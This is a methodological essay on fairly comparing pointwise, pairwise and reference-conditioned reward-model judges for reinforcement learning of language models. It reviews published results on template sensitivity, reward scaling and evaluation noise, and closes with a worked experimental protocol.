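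Dou and colleagues seem to have chosen one setting for each model rather than one for each category of question. They put POLAR-7B 26.2 points ahead of its best rival in science and technology, which implies that the rival scored 54.8 per cent. But InternLM2-Reward-20B scored 60.7 per cent in that category when it had the reference, which would cut the lead to 20.3 points. The difference between 54.8 and 60.7 is only about five questions, so choosing the higher-scoring setting in each category would mostly mean choosing by chance. It would be better still to choose each model's setting on separate questions and then test it once.

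The published comparison is close to the right one for a developer who has a reference for every prompt. However, only POLAR received references in the published PPO runs, and the comparison doesn't show how Skywork-27B would perform if it were trained with them.

### Separating training from scoring

A two-by-two design independently varies whether the reward model trains with references and whether it has a reference when it scores. The table shows which combinations the studies covered so far have tested.

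| | Scores without a reference | Scores with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Trains without references | Scalar and generative models: accuracy and trained policies | Scalar models: accuracy only. Generative models: accuracy and trained policies |
| Trains with references | Empty | Scalar and generative models: accuracy and trained policies |

For scalar models, the results in the top left and bottom right cells come from POLAR's ablation, which used models that share a base model. The top right cell contains the accuracy of Skywork-27B and InternLM2-Reward-20B, which fell by about 2 points when the models were given references. Dou and colleagues also ran PPO under this condition but published no scores from it. The generative results come mainly from RLLM's mathematics experiment, which used both prompted judges and judges trained separately for each format.

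In the ablation, using references affected the reward models' accuracy much more than the trained policies' scores. The smaller reward model chose correctly in 72.6 per cent of preference comparisons when it trained and scored with references, and in 63.3 per cent when it did neither. For the larger model, the figures were 76.5 and 70.8 per cent. The policies' scores differed by 1 to 2 points. One reason may be that the preference test used the top-ranked response as the reference, which gave the reward model an example of what the annotators liked.

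A comparison between opposite corners of the table combines the effect of training with references and the effect of scoring with them. Suppose a policy reaches 60 with a reward model that never uses references and 63 with one that trains and scores with them. If the second reward model still produced a policy at 62 when it scored without references, training would account for two of the three points and the references' information for one. If the policy reached only 57, the references would appear to be worth six points. But a reward model trained only with references may also do badly without them because the input is unfamiliar, which is the reverse of Skywork's problem.

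The developer can avoid this by leaving the reference out of a random half of the training examples. The same model then learns to score with and without a reference, so removing the reference at scoring time is a fair test. Replacing the reference with one from another problem, as in the ExpRL experiments, keeps the length and layout of the prompt the same, but it also measures the harm done by misleading information. This second test is therefore useful alongside the first but can't replace it.

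The same design works for comparing pointwise and pairwise formats, by varying whether the input contains one response or two during training and during scoring. PaTaRM's judge became more accurate when its input changed from one response to two without further training, so an unfamiliar format does not always reduce accuracy.

### Template and wording

Each format needs its own instructions and layout, so a comparison of formats is always partly a comparison of templates. To find out how much wording can matter, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 changes to items from the original RewardBench. Most of the changes should leave the better response better:

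- Template changes add material around the text, such as ten quotation marks on each side or a meaningless web address.
- Natural changes imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typing errors and the mistakes that speech recognition makes.
- Subject-specific changes alter details such as variable names in code or the way a mathematics solution presents its final answer.

All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy when the wording of their inputs changed, and some of the more adversarial changes pushed accuracy below 50 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Losses were similar for the seven scalar models, which read one response at a time, and the three generative models, which read two together. Neither format seems to protect a reward model from changes in wording, though three generative models are a small sample.

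The mathematics items in RewardBench can hide this weakness because every correct solution puts its answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two styles, accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to as low as 73, so part of the original accuracy came from recognising the layout. If one judge relied on the layout more than another, it would gain an unfair advantage on the benchmark.

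Another change, which is directly relevant to references, puts the better response in the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. A scalar model could in principle gain from this by favouring the response it had just read, but the one Wu and colleagues trained became less accurate. Skywork and InternLM2 also did worse with a good answer in the prompt.

The choice of wording can even reverse a ranking of reward models. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. The remedy in the same paper provides a clearer example because it compares models trained on the same human ratings. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each response y as y′, and then trained a scalar model f to minimise the average of

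(f(x, y) − s)² + α · (f(x, y) − f(x, y′))²

where x is the prompt, s is the human rating and α is 10. The first term fits the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The table shows the percentage of correct choices with the original items and with the altered ones.

| Category | Standard model, original | Model with penalty, original | Standard model, altered | Model with penalty, altered |
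|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The standard model is better in all four categories with the original wording, but only in safety with altered wording. The extra text from the paraphrases explains only part of the gain. In chat, accuracy fell by 15.3 points for the standard model, 12.2 for a model that used the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, and 7.9 for the model with the penalty.

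Wu and colleagues also used both reward models to pick the best of 64 responses, and fine-tuned a language model on the chosen responses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct preferred the outputs obtained with the penalised reward model in up to 59 per cent of comparisons. When Wu and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates in the three settings were 58, 57 and 52 per cent, based on 100 to 250 comparisons each, so the last figure could easily be chance. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the paraphrases for training, so its preferences are not fully independent. None of these tests used PPO or GRPO, which give a policy far more opportunity to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

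Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, addressed the same problem by changing the training pairs. A language model rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to detect the change. It also learns to treat two answers as tied when neither is relevant to the question. They report better results on reWordBench and in best-of-N sampling. In a study of formats, either remedy would be a confound if only one of the judges received it.

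Each format should get the same number of candidate templates, perhaps five, and the developer should choose among them on separate data. The spread in accuracy between templates is also worth publishing. If accuracy varies by 4 points across five wordings of the pairwise prompt, a 2-point lead over the pointwise format is weak evidence that the pairwise format is better.

### What the judge has learned and what it can see

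Wang and colleagues trained RRC's generative judges on preference labels and written human feedback, but trained their scalar models on the labels alone. The generative judges' higher ranking accuracy may therefore come partly from the written feedback. The comparison is still a reasonable way to find out which kind of judge makes better use of a given data set.

A generative judge trained on the labels alone would separate these effects. A second check would be a hybrid model that learns to write the feedback and then scores the response with a scalar output layer. The problem does not affect RRC's main result, because the same generative judge produced both the win counts and the verdict probabilities.

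The reward models should also see the same parts of each rollout. Many policies write out their reasoning before the final answer, and the developer can show this reasoning to the reward model or hide it, as in RRC. POLAR's strawberry example shows how much this choice can change a score. A response that counted the r's correctly and answered 3 scored −6.48. One that counted only two r's but still answered 3 scored −9.29, close to the −9.52 for a short wrong answer. A reward model that read only the final answer would have given both responses that answered 3 the same score.

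A judge that sees the policy's reasoning can penalise an answer that is correct only by luck, but the policy also has more text with which to mislead it. Either showing or hiding the reasoning can be sensible in a finished product. In a study of formats, though, if some judges saw the reasoning and others didn't, the effect of that difference would look like an effect of the format.

### Judge calls, reward scale and drift

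As RLLM's results showed, unequal numbers of judgements can make formats hard to compare. Even with equal numbers of calls, formats can use different numbers of tokens. Suppose that a prompt has 200 tokens, each response has 600, and the judge writes 500. A pointwise call then uses 1,300 tokens and a pairwise call 1,900. For a group of eight rollouts, comparing all pairs in both orders takes 56 calls and about 106,000 tokens. With the same number of tokens, a pointwise judge can score every rollout ten times, or seven times if each call includes a 600-token reference.

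If the pairwise judge scores both responses, as RLLM's did, the 56 calls produce 14 scores per rollout. A fair comparison should preserve this advantage of the format. Reading a token usually takes less GPU time than writing one, so measured GPU time is a better basis for the final budget than a token count.

Scalar models need separate treatment because repeated calls return the same score. A developer choosing between finished models can call the scalar model once per rollout, run the generative judge with its usual amount of compute, and plot both results against total training time. The developer can also match the compute of the two runs by giving the scalar model's run more rollouts or training steps.

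A fair comparison must also account for the scale of the scores, because in PPO the same penalty coefficient β restrains a policy more when its reward model's scores are closer together. Dou and colleagues used one set of PPO settings throughout, but the reward models' scores may have had quite different ranges. POLAR's scores in the strawberry example run from 0.69 down to −10.94. If the other models' ranges differed and the training software did not rescale the scores, the policies faced different effective penalties.

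GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, but Agnihotri and Kapoor used the Dr. GRPO variant because they wanted the scale of their calibrated probabilities to affect the update. With Dr. GRPO, a judge whose scores are close together trains the policy more slowly. The slower training is useful if the judge's uncertainty is justified, but misleading if the judge just uses a narrow part of the scale.

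To compare formats, the developer can score a few thousand rollouts from the starting policy and multiply each reward model's scores by a constant, chosen so that all the reward models have the same average spread within groups. The constants then stay fixed. The developer should also try the same small set of β values for each format. Plotting quality against drift from the reference policy helps too, since one reward model may look better at step 100 only because its policy has moved further by then.

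### Checkpoints, base models and evaluators

Training curves can cross within a few steps, so the rule for choosing a checkpoint should be set before the results are seen. The simplest rule is to compare all policies at the same fixed step. A second comparison can select each policy's best checkpoint on a development set and run the final test on different prompts.

The separate test matters because evaluation noise can be as large as the effects people want to measure. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated the same checkpoint twice on MATH-500 and got 74.85 and 73.90 per cent, because the output of the software that generates the answers varies between runs. If this pair is typical, a single evaluation has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the best of ten equally good checkpoints would look about one point better than it is.

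The base model is another condition to match, since RewardBench 2 found that policies turned out worse when the reward model came from a different lineage. A shared base model doesn't seem to explain POLAR's results, though. POLAR was developed from an InternLM model, but POLAR-7B's lead over WorldPM-72B was 2.7 points with the InternLM policy, 6.7 with the Llama one, and 2.1 and 3.3 with the two Qwen ones. Skywork-8B didn't do unusually well with the Llama policy either, although both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It raised that policy's average by 1.9 points and the other three by 1.4 to 2.1.

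The pool of models that generated POLAR's pre-training text included three of the four policies it later trained (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct). The pool also included 78 checkpoints of the base version of the fourth, InternLM3-8B. POLAR may therefore have learned patterns in these models' outputs before scoring them. Leaving one policy's whole model family out of the pool would show whether this matters for a new policy.

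The cleanest way to compare formats is to build every judge from one base model. Agnihotri and Kapoor came close to this with a control judge that used the same base model, prompt, order-averaging and calibration as their own judge but produced a probability differently. Repeating the study with a second base model would show whether the result holds more widely.

The final evaluator should be independent of the rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor graded all their policies against reference answers and never with a reward model. This isn't possible for open-ended tasks, where a language model usually does the grading. That model should come from a different family than the judges, the model that labelled their training data, and the model that wrote the references. If GPT-4o wrote the references and a related model graded the final answers, the reference-conditioned run could score higher because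 its policy learned GPT-4o's style.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a generative judge should read one response, two responses, or one response with a reference. The policy has 1.7 billion parameters, and all the judges start from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. **Write the plan.** The developer chooses the main measure, the checkpoint rule and the smallest difference that would affect a decision, such as 1.5 points, before any policy training starts.
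2. **Collect the data.** The judges' training set has 30,000 prompts, each with three responses that people have ranked. A separate set of 8,000 prompts for reinforcement learning contains equal numbers of mathematics problems with known answers and open-ended requests. Each of the 8,000 has a reference from one strong model, and the developer removes mathematics references with wrong answers.
3. **Train the judges.** Each ranking provides three comparisons: best against middle, best against worst, and middle against worst. The pointwise, pairwise and reference-trained judges all learn from these three, without human explanations. For a random half of the prompts, the reference-trained judge also sees the best response as a reference when it scores the other two.
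4. **Set the scoring conditions.** Every judge writes its reasoning and gives scores from 0 to 10. The developer chooses one of five templates for each condition on held-out rankings, hides the policy's reasoning from all judges, and equalises the spread of their scores on the starting policy's rollouts.
5. **Train the policies.** All reinforcement learning runs use GRPO with groups of eight, the same prompts in the same order, and the same number of steps.

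Step 3 uses all three comparisons so that every judge is trained on the same texts. It is unclear whether this was the case in POLAR's ablation. The judge trained with references is also trained to work without one, so it can fill the empty cell of the two-by-two design.

The developer then trains policies in nine ways.

| Run | How the policy learns | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Average of ten scores per rollout | With the starting policy, for the total gain |
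| Pairwise | All pairs in both orders | With pointwise, for the effect of the format |
| Pointwise with an added reference | Seven scores per rollout from the pointwise judge, with the reference in its prompt | With pointwise, for the effect of an unfamiliar reference |
| Reference-trained, with reference | Seven scores per rollout | With the next run, for the reference's information |
| Reference-trained, without reference | Ten scores per rollout from the same judge | With pointwise, for the effect of training with references |
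| Random-reward floor | The pointwise judge's scores, shuffled within each group | With pointwise, for the value of the judgements |
| Answer-key ceiling | Answer key for mathematics, pointwise judge for other prompts | With pointwise, for the cost of judging without the key |
| Fine-tuning only | Supervised fine-tuning on the references | With reference-trained, for the value of reinforcement learning |
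| Fine-tuning, then pointwise | Supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with the pointwise judge | With reference-trained, for the value of reading references during scoring |

Shuffling the judge's scores within each group gives a stricter baseline than drawing random scores. Each group keeps the same set of advantages, so the updates have a similar size, but the scores no longer carry information about which rollout is better. If training on shuffled scores improves the policy by 2 points, we can credit the judge only with gains beyond that.

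The answer key sets only a rough upper limit on performance, because a judge that gives partial credit can do better than it on hard problems, as ExpRL's judge did in mathematics. The developer should therefore report results separately for problems the starting policy often solves and problems it almost never solves.

Evaluation uses an answer key for mathematics problems that do not appear in training. For open-ended requests, two language models from unrelated families compare the policies' answers in both orders, and people check a random sample. One of these evaluators also rates the policy at regular intervals during training, alongside the judge's own score, to detect over-optimisation.

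Repeated seeds take the most compute. Each repetition should retrain the judge as well as the policy, because the study is about a way of building judges and one judge may be unusually good or bad. If results vary between repetitions with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between two runs extends about 2.3 points either way with three repetitions per run, 1.5 points with five and 1 point with nine. In POLAR's ablation, the reference's effect was between 1 and 2 points, so three seeds would probably be too few to measure an effect of that size.

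Confidence intervals calculated over test problems, like those of Agnihotri and Kapoor, do not include this variation between training runs. They are still useful for showing whether the test has enough problems.

Eight of the nine runs use reinforcement learning, so five repetitions require 40 such runs. Most of Dou and colleagues' PPO runs used 32 GPUs for about 48 hours each. At that scale, the 40 runs would take over 61,000 GPU-hours, excluding the judges' training. Agnihotri and Kapoor needed only one GPU for their 1.7-billion-parameter policy and another for the judge, and repetition is far more practical at that scale.

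However, a small policy may exploit a judge more slowly than a large one. Once the small study has identified the most important difference, the developer should repeat that comparison with a larger policy and train it long enough for the independent rating to peak.
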